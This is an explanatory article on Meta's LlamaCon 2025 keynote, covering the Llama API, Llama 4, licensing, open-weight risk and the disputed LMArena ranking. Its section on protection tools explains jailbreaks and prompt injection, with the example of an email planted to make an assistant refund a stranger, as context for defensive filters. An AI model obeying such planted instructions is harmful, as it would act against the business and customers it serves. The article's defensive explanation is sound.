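# Meta's LlamaCon 2025 opening keynote and its open-weights AI strategy

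## What was the LlamaCon keynote, and what did it announce?

LlamaCon 2025 was Meta's first conference for developers who build software on Llama, its family of language models. The one-day event took place in Menlo Park, California, on 29 April 2025. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, gave the opening keynote with Manohar Paluri, a vice-president of AI, and Angela Fan, a research scientist. In about half an hour, they launched the Llama API, which lets programs use Llama models running on Meta's computers. They also presented the Llama 4 models, released earlier that month, and argued that developers do better with models they can download and keep.

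A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns in training. Engineers also call these numbers parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A company can keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through its own service, as OpenAI did with the models behind ChatGPT. This is a closed model. A company can also publish open weights, which anyone may download, usually under licence conditions and without the training data. Llama's weights were open in this sense. Meta usually calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, requires more than downloadable weights.

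An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send a request to a model on someone else's computers and get an answer back. Companies normally offer closed models this way, but they can offer open-weight models through an API too. Developers can fine-tune a model for a particular job by training it further on their own examples. If the model's weights are open, they can do this on their own machines and keep the result. They can fine-tune a closed model only if its owner offers the option, and the tuned model normally stays on the owner's servers.

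Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, according to *With Its Llama API Service, Meta Platforms Finally Becomes A Cloud* (2025), an article in the data-centre trade publication The Next Platform. The programmer Simon Willison described the later releases in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025). Llama 3 appeared in April 2024 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 added a 405-billion-parameter model in July, too big for most people's hardware, and Llama 3.2 added models in September that were small enough to run on Willison's phone. Llama 3.3 followed in December with 70 billion parameters, and Meta claimed it performed nearly as well as the 405-billion model. Llama 4 arrived on Saturday 5 April 2025. By the day of the conference, Meta counted 1.2 billion downloads, up from 650 million the previous December, as an attendee reported in AEI's *Agents,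 Access, and Advantage* (2025). One developer can account for many downloads, so the figure does not show how many people use the models.

### The talk in order

The keynote began at about 10:15 a.m. Pacific time. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) reported a smaller crowd in the hall than at Connect, the annual Meta conference where Llama had until then been one topic among several. *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon*, by the journalist Christian Winkler, put the online audience at 30,000 across Facebook and YouTube.

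Cox started with the doubts people had about Meta's plans two years earlier. He recalled people inside the company saying "You guys are nuts". Some asked whether it made sense to pay for training a model and then give it away, and others whether courting developers would distract Meta from putting the best possible model into its own products. Outside the company, he said, people feared that open models would fall into the wrong hands and doubted that they could come close to the best closed ones. He used a photograph from Facebook's early days to link this scepticism to the company's beginnings, and Engadget took him to be implying that Meta had been something of an underdog. He went on to make his case for openness, telling the audience that government and industry now broadly agreed open source was "here to stay".

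Cox then discussed Llama 4. His slides featured many llamas, including a very muscular one for Behemoth, the largest model in the family, which Meta had not released. He moved on to the Meta AI app, a standalone assistant that the company had launched that morning. The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant app and Llama API platform* reported that the app ran on Llama 4, accepted text or speech, and had a Discover feed where people could show others how they were using it. Cox said Meta included the feed because many people did not know what to do with Meta AI or what it was capable of.

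He then showed Farmer.Chat, an advice service for small farmers, as an example of what outside developers had built with Llama. He also promised "dot" releases of Llama 4, presumably like Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but gave no dates. Next he introduced the Llama API, which Paluri and Fan demonstrated. Cox returned for the last part to present some of Meta's recent research: Locate 3D, a system that finds objects in three-dimensional surroundings, and the work behind the creative tools in Edits, Meta's video-editing app.

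The keynote introduced no new Llama model, apart from a small one in the API for customers to fine-tune. Meta's blog post of the same day, *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), also covered other items, including protection tools for people who run Llama and grants worth over $1.5 million to ten recipients. In the rest of the public programme, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held separate conversations with Ali Ghodsi of the data company Databricks and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

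### Llama 4

The Llama 4 family had three members in April 2025, two of which developers could download.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts | Claimed context length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens | released |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens | released |
| Behemoth | about 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | – | previewed only |

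The second and third columns differ because the models use a design called a mixture of experts. In a conventional, "dense" model, every parameter takes part in the computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects which of them process a given token. In Maverick, these divided layers alternate with dense ones. At each divided layer, a token goes through one expert that processes every token and one of 128 others. As a result, only about 4 percent of Maverick's parameters are active for any one token, and about 16 percent of Scout's. The term "expert" is slightly misleading because nobody assigns subjects to the blocks. The model learns the routing during training, along with everything else.

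This design saves computation, and therefore time and money, but not memory, because the next token may need a different expert and all of them have to stay loaded. Willison passed on one user's measurements for Scout on a Mac, where it took about 216 gigabytes at full 16-bit precision and about 61 gigabytes with each weight compressed to 4 bits. An Nvidia H100, the standard data-centre chip of the time, has 80 gigabytes, so The Next Platform's statement that Scout fits on a single H100 can only be true of a compressed version. Maverick needs a server with eight H100s. Neither model would run on an ordinary gaming card, which mattered to developers who had liked the small Llama 3 models because they ran on one.

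Behemoth was unavailable outside Meta, but the company used it as a "teacher" to help train the two smaller models.

Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at one time, including the question, any accompanying documents and the conversation so far. A token is usually roughly three-quarters of an English word, so Scout's claimed context length of 10 million tokens would hold about 7.5 million words. As an example, Cox said a user could drop in the entire US tax code and ask for help with a tax return.

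In practice, developers got much less than the 10 million tokens Meta advertised for Scout. In the first days after the release, Willison found that two of the companies hosting Scout capped it at 128,000 tokens and a third at 328,000. He also pointed to one of Meta's own notebooks, which gave a limit of 1.4 million tokens on a server with eight H100s. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gave limits of about 1 million for Scout and 430,000 for Maverick on the same hardware. The Llama API itself accepted 128,000 tokens for every model, or 1.3 percent of the figure advertised for Scout, according to *Meta Llama*, part of the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many AI services. Scout may well accept 10 million tokens in principle, but a developer who signed up for Meta's own service after hearing the tax-code example could not have tried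 anything on that scale there.

Maverick's benchmark scores were also in dispute by the time Cox spoke, because Meta had entered a different, experimental version of the model in a popular public ranking.

### How the Llama API worked

Before the keynote, developers who wanted to use Llama had to run it themselves or use a cloud company that offered it. With the API, Meta began hosting the models for them. "You can now start using Llama with one line of code," Cox said, according to *Meta introduces Llama application programming interface to attract AI developers* (2025), a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post.

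Suppose a firm wants a model that answers its clients' tax questions, a use for which Meta's documentation includes a sample dataset. The firm's developer first gets an API key with one click. The key is a string of characters that identifies the customer with each request. The developer can then try the Llama models in a "playground", a web page for typing prompts and comparing the answers, before writing any code.

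The next step is to connect the firm's software. Meta supplied its own kits for the programming languages Python and TypeScript, but it also made the service compatible with the kit that OpenAI gives its customers. A program written for OpenAI's models can therefore send its requests to Llama in the same form. The developer only has to replace OpenAI's web address with Meta's, put in the new key, and pick a Llama model by name. Groq, a chip company that worked with Meta on the service, said the change took three lines of code. Winkler was unimpressed by this part, since nearly all the free tools for running open models already offered the same compatibility. It was not technically new, but it let an OpenAI customer try Llama in an afternoon and switch back just as easily.

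Meta's *Fine-tuning and evaluation (Preview)* describes how to fine-tune a model. The developer prepares a file of example conversations, each ending with the answer the model should give. The minimum is ten examples, but Meta recommends several hundred and says their quality matters more than their number. The developer can write them from its own records or generate them with a model. It then uploads the file, optionally sets part of it aside for testing, and starts training Llama 3.3 8B, the only model available for tuning. This is a small model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had not previously released.

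The three settings to choose are the number of epochs, which is the number of training passes through the whole file; the batch size, which is the number of examples processed before each adjustment of the weights; and the learning rate, which governs how large each adjustment is. If the tax firm has 600 examples and keeps back 100 for testing, a batch size of 10 gives 50 adjustments per pass, or 150 over three passes. A learning rate that is too high can make the model worse, and one that is too low can leave it hardly changed.

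The developer then uses the service to test the tuned model on the 100 examples it has not trained on. Automatic graders score the answers, either by looking for particular wording or by measuring how close the meaning is to that of a reference answer. Checking the wording is enough when a question has a single correct figure, but advice in full sentences has to be graded on meaning. The purpose of tuning is to reduce cost, because a small model that has learned one job well can match a much larger one at that job while being cheaper and faster to run.

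If the firm is satisfied, it can use the tuned model through the API like any other. It can also download the weights in the standard format of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and run them on its own machines or with another provider. Paluri made this the main selling point on stage: "Whatever model you customise is yours to take wherever you want". Winkler called the arrangement extremely practical and much more open than OpenAI's, but noted that other services already offered something similar and did not restrict customers to Llama. The main change was that Meta, the model's maker, now offered it too.

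Meta also promised not to train its AI models on customers' prompts or the answers they received. Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* still allows the company to use that material to provide the service, study how customers use it, enforce its acceptable-use rules and comply with the law, but not to target advertising. The commitment on training is fairly strong, but Meta does not promise never to look at what customers send. A firm that wanted that assurance for confidential tax files would have to run the downloaded model itself.

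Meta released all of this as a limited free preview. Developers had to apply, and Meta's *Introducing Llama API* restricted the offer to those based in the United States. Fine-tuning went to selected customers first, with a wider release due in the following "weeks and months". Meta announced no prices, although The Next Platform already described the API as a pay-per-use service that turned the company into a cloud provider. Meta's *Rate limits* lists 10 requests and 250,000 tokens a minute for each model, shared across a customer's whole team, so two prompts at the full 128,000 tokens would exceed a minute's allowance. These limits are enough for a prototype but far too low for a product with many users. The service was still in preview when Meta shut it down in July 2026, according to Promptfoo's *Meta Llama API*.

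### Cerebras, Groq and the question of speed

Meta partnered with Cerebras and Groq to serve customers who needed faster answers. The two companies used specialised chips of their own design for inference (running a trained model to get answers), whereas most of the industry used graphics processors (GPUs) such as the H100. Developers could request experimental access, which let them choose a Cerebras or Groq version of Llama 4 by name in the Llama API. Meta would track all the usage in one place. It reserved blocks of computing capacity in Cerebras's North American data centres.

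Cerebras' *Meta unleashes Llama API running 18x faster than OpenAI* (2025) gave the headline figures: over 2,600 tokens a second for Llama 4 Scout on its chips, against about 130 for ChatGPT and about 25 for DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models had caused a stir that January. Someone reading a chatbot's reply would barely notice the difference between the first two, since 130 tokens a second is already faster than anyone reads. It matters when a program calls a model many times in a row and each call needs the answer to the one before. Take an assistant that makes ten such calls, each producing 500 tokens. That is 5,000 tokens in all, which take about 2 seconds at 2,600 tokens a second and about 38 seconds at 130. At DeepSeek's 25 they take more than three minutes. (The real times would all be somewhat longer, because a model also has to process each prompt before it starts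 to answer.)

The measurements came from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models and the services that host them, but Cerebras chose which measurements to compare. The comparisons involve different models as well as different chips. Scout, with 17 billion active parameters, takes little compute to run, and DeepSeek's model is far larger, so some of the gap isn't due to Cerebras's hardware. The figures also don't measure whether Scout's answers were as good. Cerebras added that the gains may vary with the workload, configuration and models tested.

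Comparing the chips on the same model is fairer. On Llama 4, a chart from Cerebras showed 2,648 tokens a second for its own system, 747 for its competitor SambaNova and 600 for Groq, while Techzine's *Meta presents Llama API for developers* put Groq at about 460 for Scout. At those speeds, the ten calls take Groq between 8 and 11 seconds, which makes Cerebras four to six times as fast rather than twenty. The preview, though, ordinarily limited customers to 10 requests a minute. If that limit also applied to the Cerebras versions, an assistant that finished its ten calls in 2 seconds would have had to wait most of a minute before making another.

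## What case did Meta make for open weights, and does it hold?

A closed model can be just as fast and as easy to call as Llama, so the API alone gave developers no reason to prefer open weights. Meta made that case separately. Cox and Paluri presented part of it in the keynote, and a Spotify engineer gave an example later in the day. Zuckerberg made much of the rest in his conversation with Ali Ghodsi and in two interviews around the time of the event.

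Cox's first argument was that Meta itself was once a startup and was built on open source. The early Facebook did run on free software, such as the programming language PHP and the database MySQL. This history may explain why Meta's engineers like the idea of openness, but it is a weak argument for Llama, because the licences for that software let any company use it, at any size and for any purpose, and Llama's licence does not.

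### Control

The argument about control is much better. Paluri told developers that a model they customised was theirs to take away, and Zuckerberg explained why this matters in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, recorded the day before the conference. He said a company that sells access to a closed model can change it overnight and refuse requests it dislikes, and that it limits how far customers can adapt the model. A firm with its own copy of the weights can keep using the version it tested its product against. With a closed model, it may have to repeat months of testing when the owner retires that version.

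The best evidence that open weights let customers change hosts came in July 2026, when Meta closed the Llama API preview. Customers that had downloaded their tuned models could move them to another host and keep using them.

Zuckerberg admitted that this control takes work. Running a model is harder than calling an established service, and not all the companies that host open models do it well. He said several of them had bugs in their versions of Llama 4 at launch. Others compress a model to save money, and developers had complained that they could not tell which shortcuts a host was taking. He therefore described the Llama API as a "reference implementation", a plain version that developers could trust to behave as Meta intended. Most developers will still rent somebody else's machines, but open weights let them choose the host and switch if the service gets worse.

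At a Fortune conference in December 2024, Paluri dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea of enclosing AI and offering "an API for intelligence" (Kali Hays, 2024, *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'*). Less than five months later he presented an API on stage. Portable weights answer most of the charge of inconsistency, because Paluri had objected to enclosure, and an API encloses a model only if there is no other way to get it. Anyone who accepted the licence could download Scout and Maverick before the API existed, and customers could take their tuned models elsewhere. But this answer depends on Meta publishing the weights of whatever models the API serves, which it could offer an API without doing. If Meta kept a model's weights private and served it through the API, Paluri's original objection would apply.

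### Cost and fit

Meta also pointed to the savings from small tuned models. In a session after the keynote, the Spotify engineer, Karim Liman-Tinguiri, said a fine-tuned Llama helped keep down costs and waiting times in features such as AI playlists, according to Engadget. Listeners request these playlists by typing a description such as "jazz music for a roadtrip". Spotify also feeds back what people do with the songs so the recommendations can improve. Its AI DJ used OpenAI's models when it started in 2023, so Spotify had switched to Llama from a competitor.

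The Spotify example is a good one, but it shows the benefit of small tuned models in general. Spotify could presumably have saved much of the same money with another company's open weights. An open model also isn't cheaper for everyone. Suppose a server costs $3 an hour to rent and a hosted model of similar quality costs 30 cents per million tokens. A firm renting its own server would have to process 10 million tokens an hour, around the clock, to break even. A large music service can do that easily, but a small firm with a few hundred queries a day would spend less paying by the token.

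A Linux Foundation paper made a broader estimate, that companies using proprietary AI tools spend over three times as much as those using open ones. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over open source AI claims* pointed out that Meta sponsored the paper, so the estimate is not independent support.

A more awkward problem was that Llama 4 had no small model. In an interview published on the day of the conference, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the most popular Llama 3 model was the 8-billion-parameter version. He said a Llama 4 counterpart, known inside Meta as "Little Llama", would probably follow within a few months. Until then, developers who were persuaded by Meta's argument but needed a small model had to use an older Llama model or a competitor's.

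### Downloads and derivatives

Meta also cited Llama's popularity as evidence. It said that Llama had been downloaded 1.2 billion times and that thousands of developers were making tens of thousands of derivative models, meaning altered versions of Llama. The attendee who wrote for AEI attributed the download figure to Zuckerberg and the statement about derivatives to Cox. Mezha's *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report, also attributes the statement about derivatives to Cox but gives only "Meta" as the source of the download figure. Zuckerberg is therefore the more likely source of that figure.

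An automated system that reinstalls a model each night adds 365 downloads a year to that total, while a developer who tries Llama for an afternoon and deletes it adds one. The total also doesn't measure whether people preferred Llama to the alternatives.

Cox said the derivatives were downloaded hundreds of thousands of times a month. If he meant all of them together, each averaged only around ten downloads a month. Llama's total had grown by 550 million since December, or about 110 million a month, so the derivatives would account for less than 1 percent of downloads. Companies that tune Llama for their own use have no reason to publish the results, so those models would not show up in these figures. Still, the public figures suggest that many derivatives are experiments and few are widely used products.

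### "Mix and match"

After the keynote, Zuckerberg told Ghodsi that developers could "mix and match" open models. Ghodsi said Databricks had seen many customers using Llama on top of DeepSeek. The simplest way to mix models is to send each task to whichever model does it best, which developers can also do with closed models.

Zuckerberg made a stronger argument to Patel, based on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. He estimated that the small model could keep 90 or 95 percent of the larger one's intelligence at a tenth of the size. A developer could also distil from two larger models, say Llama for images and another for code, and get a model better suited to the purpose than either. Open weights help a great deal with distillation because someone who runs the larger model can see the probability it gives to every possible next token,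 whereas an ordinary chat service returns only the finished text.

He also warned that distillation can pass on the values a model picks up from its makers, along with security flaws in code. He thought developers could manage this fairly safely in subjects where a computer can check the answers, but found it "quite fraught" for language in general.

The argument supports having several good open models, but not choosing Llama in particular. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's Llama 2 licence barred customers from using the model to improve other language models. Llama 4's licence allowed this, but as Patel pointed out to Zuckerberg, the name of any model trained with Llama had to begin with "Llama". A developer who blended Llama with other companies' models would still have to name the result after Llama.

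### Is Llama open source?

The Open Source Initiative has argued for years that Meta should not use the term "open source". In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, written about the Llama 3 models, it objected that the licence restricts what people may do with a model and discriminates between users, both of which break its long-standing definition for software. Its newer definition for AI also requires a developer to release the parameters, the training code, the software that assembled the dataset, and whatever training data the law allows it to share, according to its *Text of the keynote at All Things Open*. Meta published the parameters and the code for running the models, but not the training code or the dataset.

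Llama 4 did not fix these problems. Its users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires a company to get separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Only a company's size at that time counts, so a startup that later grew past 700 million could go on using the model. The clause affects a handful of giants, as Zuckerberg told Patel he intended. He thought Microsoft, Amazon or Google should discuss a business arrangement with Meta before selling a model that had cost it billions. He did not consider the licence onerous and said complaints came mainly from "open-source purists". Patel had already offered DeepSeek, which used the permissive MIT licence, as a counterexample.

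Zuckerberg's reply is good enough for most American developers, since the 700-million clause does not affect a firm with ten thousand customers. It does not help Europeans. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence's rights over multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole family. A Berlin startup may not build an app on Scout, though a Berlin resident may use one built by an American company. The case for control therefore fails for European developers, who have no right to build on the models. Winkler noted that the speakers repeatedly praised openness without mentioning this exclusion or the freer licences of some competitors.

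Meta dropped both limits from its hosted service in July 2026, when it renamed the Llama API the Meta Model API, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). Those terms cover the service and do not change the licence on the downloadable Llama 4 weights.

Meta may have had a financial reason to call its models "open source". Willison found it credible that Meta used the term partly because the EU's AI Act exempts some models released under free and open-source licences. Under the Act's definition, such licences must let people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that shuts out European developers seems unlikely to meet that definition.

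### Why would Meta give the weights away?

Even sympathetic observers struggled to see what Meta gained from open weights. Abhishek Nagaraj of the University of California, Berkeley, called it "the big puzzle" and found the policy hard to justify in purely economic terms (Fortune, 2024). Meta expected to spend up to $40 billion on capital projects across the company in 2024.

Zuckerberg told Stratechery that revenue from hosting was not a motive, even though Meta now had an API, and his reasoning is believable. Meta has a limited supply of GPUs, and each earns more improving advertising or recommendations than serving other companies' requests. He planned to charge roughly what the service cost to run, and the preview, with no prices and very low limits, was consistent with that. The 700-million clause did, however, give Meta a way to ask the largest cloud providers for income from their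 hosting of its models.

Another theory was that Meta wanted to weaken its rivals. If good models are free, OpenAI and Google cannot charge as much for theirs, while Meta still makes its money from advertising. Zuckerberg's version was more defensive: he did not want to depend on someone else's closed system again. He said Apple's rules had largely destroyed Facebook's business as a platform for other people's apps, at a time when games and apps brought in about 20 percent of its revenue. He also told Patel that some competitors might be releasing open models only because Meta did, and that they could return to closed models if it stopped, much as Android had become less open over time.

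Edward Benson (2025), in *Reading between the lines of the Llamacon Keynote*, rejected the theory about rivals and thought Meta was preparing for a new kind of computing built on AI and augmented reality, in which digital images overlay the physical world. Such a platform would need standard parts, as Linux needed the free GNU utilities. He listed small and large language models, voice models, and models that understand or generate three-dimensional scenes. Meta's insistence on the "Llama" name suggested to him that it wanted everyone to build on its parts. His view explains why a keynote for language-model developers ended with a system for finding objects in a room. Zuckerberg also compared Llama with Linux, for which other people had built the missing drivers and tools.

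But Zuckerberg also said that Meta was building Llama "first and foremost for our use cases", and that the company decided afterwards to release it. He admitted that he had expected some companies to adopt Llama as a standard, and perhaps help pay for it, but they had started their own models instead. His account seems the most plausible: Meta needed the models anyway, releasing them cost little extra, and having plenty of open models available protected it from depending on another company that controlled the platform, as Apple did.

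 It also means that Meta's openness rested on its own convenience, and developers had no promise that this would last.

### Misuse and the protection tools

In his opening, Cox mentioned misuse as a fear that outsiders had about open models two years earlier. Engadget's running log of the keynote records no attempt to answer that fear. When Paluri was asked about safety on stage in December, he talked about the benefits of openness instead, according to Hays, although reports had surfaced that year of Chinese researchers using Llama to build a model for military use.

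Meta did release protection tools on the day of the conference, and Meta's *Explore all the LlamaCon action on-demand* lists a separate developer session about them. Suppose a shop builds an assistant on Llama that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The tools would check its work at several points:

- **Llama Guard 4** is a separate model with 12 billion parameters that reads text and images. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes how it labels a user's request or the assistant's answer as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the kind of harmful content. The shop's software can then block it.
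- **Prompt Guard 2** looks for attacks on the assistant itself. These include jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email telling it to refund a stranger. It takes in only 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 words, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel.
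- **LlamaFirewall** is a framework that combines several checks. The Hacker News (2025) listed Prompt Guard 2, a check on whether the assistant's reasoning has drifted towards someone else's goal, and CodeShield, which looks for insecure code that an assistant has written.

All of these are programs that run alongside the model and are not part of its weights. A company with a closed model runs such filters on its own servers, where every request has to pass through them, but someone who downloads Llama decides whether to install them. In Help Net Security's article *LlamaFirewall*, a Meta employee said the tool worked with any system "that allows developers to incorporate additional security mechanisms", which leaves the choice with the developer. The tools can therefore help an honest developer defend an assistant against outsiders, but they cannot stop someone who runs the model to do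 harm.

Meta also trained the models themselves to refuse some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, concludes that such safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that misuse is harder to monitor. The report's most serious objection is that nobody can recall a release. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but determined ones can find another copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Meta's figure of 1.2 billion downloads therefore looks less reassuring, because Meta can't withdraw or change the copies people still have.

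Defenders of open weights reply that publishing the weights lets many more people examine a model and find its faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that this makes faults more likely to be found, though not certain to be. Finding them helps research and later models, but it helps the released model less because people can keep using the faulty copies.

Their better reply is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. By this measure, Scout and Maverick add little risk. Zuckerberg told Patel that they were in the same range as DeepSeek's models on text, and DeepSeek's weights were already public.

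Marginal risk is hard to measure, however, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear. Increases too small to look alarming can also compound. If ten releases each raise a risk by 2 percent over the previous level, together they raise it by about 22 percent. And pointing to models that are already available works only if they match the new one. Zuckerberg described Behemoth as Meta's first model near the frontier. If Meta had released its weights, it could not simply have pointed to DeepSeek, and would have needed evidence from its own tests that the model was safe to publish.

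## How was the keynote received, and why were many developers disappointed?

Many developers had already made up their minds about Llama 4 by the time Cox went on stage, 24 days after its release. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that most people had expected Meta to launch the models at LlamaCon. Because Meta released them early, the conference lost its biggest news, and the audience had time to find faults before the keynote.

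### The disputed ranking

The fault that did most damage concerned LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score that takes the strength of its opponents into account. On LMArena's scale, a model with score A should beat a model with score B with this probability:

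1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. A lead of 100 points raises that chance to 64 percent, and a lead of 10 points raises it to only about 51 percent. Many models have similar scores, so a small difference in quality can move a model a long way up or down the list.

Maverick ranked second on LMArena with 1417 points, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Meta advertised the score in its announcement. In the fine print, Meta said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Developers could not download that version. LMArena then published over 2,000 of that version's contests, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons,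 as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. When LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth, so style explains some of its success but probably not all of it.

The version of Maverick that Meta actually released ranked 32nd on 12 April. By the time Winkler wrote about the conference, it had fallen to 38th, and DeepSeek was seventh.

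Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". This did not explain why Meta had advertised the score of a model nobody could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that it would tighten its own policies. In Meta's defence, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta disclosed the customisation, but so discreetly that even Willison, who follows these releases closely, missed it. He told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me".

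An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by a Meta researcher, made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions. VentureBeat described the post as unverified. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called the claim "simply not true" and blamed uneven results on hosting companies that were still getting their versions of the models to work properly.

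In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark supports the complaint about picking a special version, but not the rumour about test questions. He had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

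### Meta's 27 private models

The dispute widened in the week of the conference, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised how LMArena treated large companies in general. The researchers analysed about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that companies were testing privately. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including models from LMArena's separate ranking for those that handle images brought Meta's total to 43.

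Private testing can inflate a score because every score has a margin of error. A company that enters the same model several times will get somewhat different scores by luck and can publish the highest. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

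LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gap between the two copies was statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. If Meta had entered 27 identical models with the same margins, about 20 points either way, the best would have scored about 20 points too high on average, enough to raise its predicted share of wins against an equally strong opponent from 50 to 53 percent.

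The paper's simulations produced larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the spread of the simulated scores determined the gain, and that the researchers had chosen that spread. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. LMArena also said that any company could test models privately under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. Cohere competes with Meta, and the paper discloses that some of its authors had entered models in the ranking.

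LMArena makes the stronger case about luck. It responds less convincingly to the point that a company testing 27 variants can learn what voters like and choose the variant that suits them best. LMArena considers this useful because it helps companies find their best model. But the Maverick variant that voters liked was not the one developers received. LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which the experimental Maverick's second place appears to contradict.

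It also promised that, after heavy private testing, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes would correct a lucky score, but they would not have exposed the experimental Maverick, because voters would presumably have kept liking its style. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a more useful note beside each leading model, giving the number of variants its maker had tested and the scores of those it didn't release.

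### How good was the released model?

The fall from second place to 38th makes Maverick look worse than it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Willison used every day, ranked only 20th. Artificial Analysis's index of seven tests at first gave Maverick 49 points, against 53 for DeepSeek's V3. Maverick came that close with fewer than half of V3's active parameters, and unlike V3, it could read images. Hosting companies typically charged $0.24 per million input tokens and $0.77 per million output tokens for Maverick, less than for V3 and up to ten times less than for GPT-4o. Lambert, who was scathing about the LMArena version, found the released one "quite smart".

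Even this index depended on how Artificial Analysis marked the answers. Scout's score rose from 36 to 43 when the company began accepting multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A".

Other results were bad. In one user's run of the aider polyglot coding benchmark, Maverick solved 16 percent of 225 tasks. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tested whether models could follow a long plot, including which characters knew what at each point. With 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent. Meta had advertised Scout as handling 10 million tokens, so the text filled only about 1 percent of its claimed capacity. Some early failures may have been due to the hosts' bugs, as Al-Dahle said, but developers choosing a model that month could judge only the versions available to them.

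At the end of LlamaCon, Zuckerberg told Nadella that Maverick was just as good as DeepSeek and much smaller. By the Artificial Analysis index, this was nearly true of DeepSeek's V3. Winkler, who was thinking of the LMArena ranking, attributed the claim to wishful thinking. DeepSeek also had R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and Meta had no such model.

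### Qwen3 and the missing reasoning model

Many people hoped Meta would announce one at LlamaCon. Ghodsi asked Zuckerberg for it on stage: "We'd love to see it. Nudge, nudge." Engadget noted that Zuckerberg kept "dancing around" the subject.

The timing made the disappointment worse, because the Chinese company Alibaba had released Qwen3 on the eve of the conference. Qwen3 is a family of eight open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Users could turn each model's reasoning on for hard problems and off for quick replies. All eight came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lacks the restrictions critics disliked in Llama's licence. In Alibaba's own tests, the largest model beat DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems, according to *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

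Llama 4 could read images, an advantage over Qwen3, which handled only text. Llama was also ahead on downloads, with 1.2 billion against the 300 million that Alibaba (2025) claimed for Qwen. But Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, while Cox had spoken of tens of thousands for Llama. The companies may not have counted in the same way, but Qwen was clearly popular with people who adapt models, the group LlamaCon was meant to win over.

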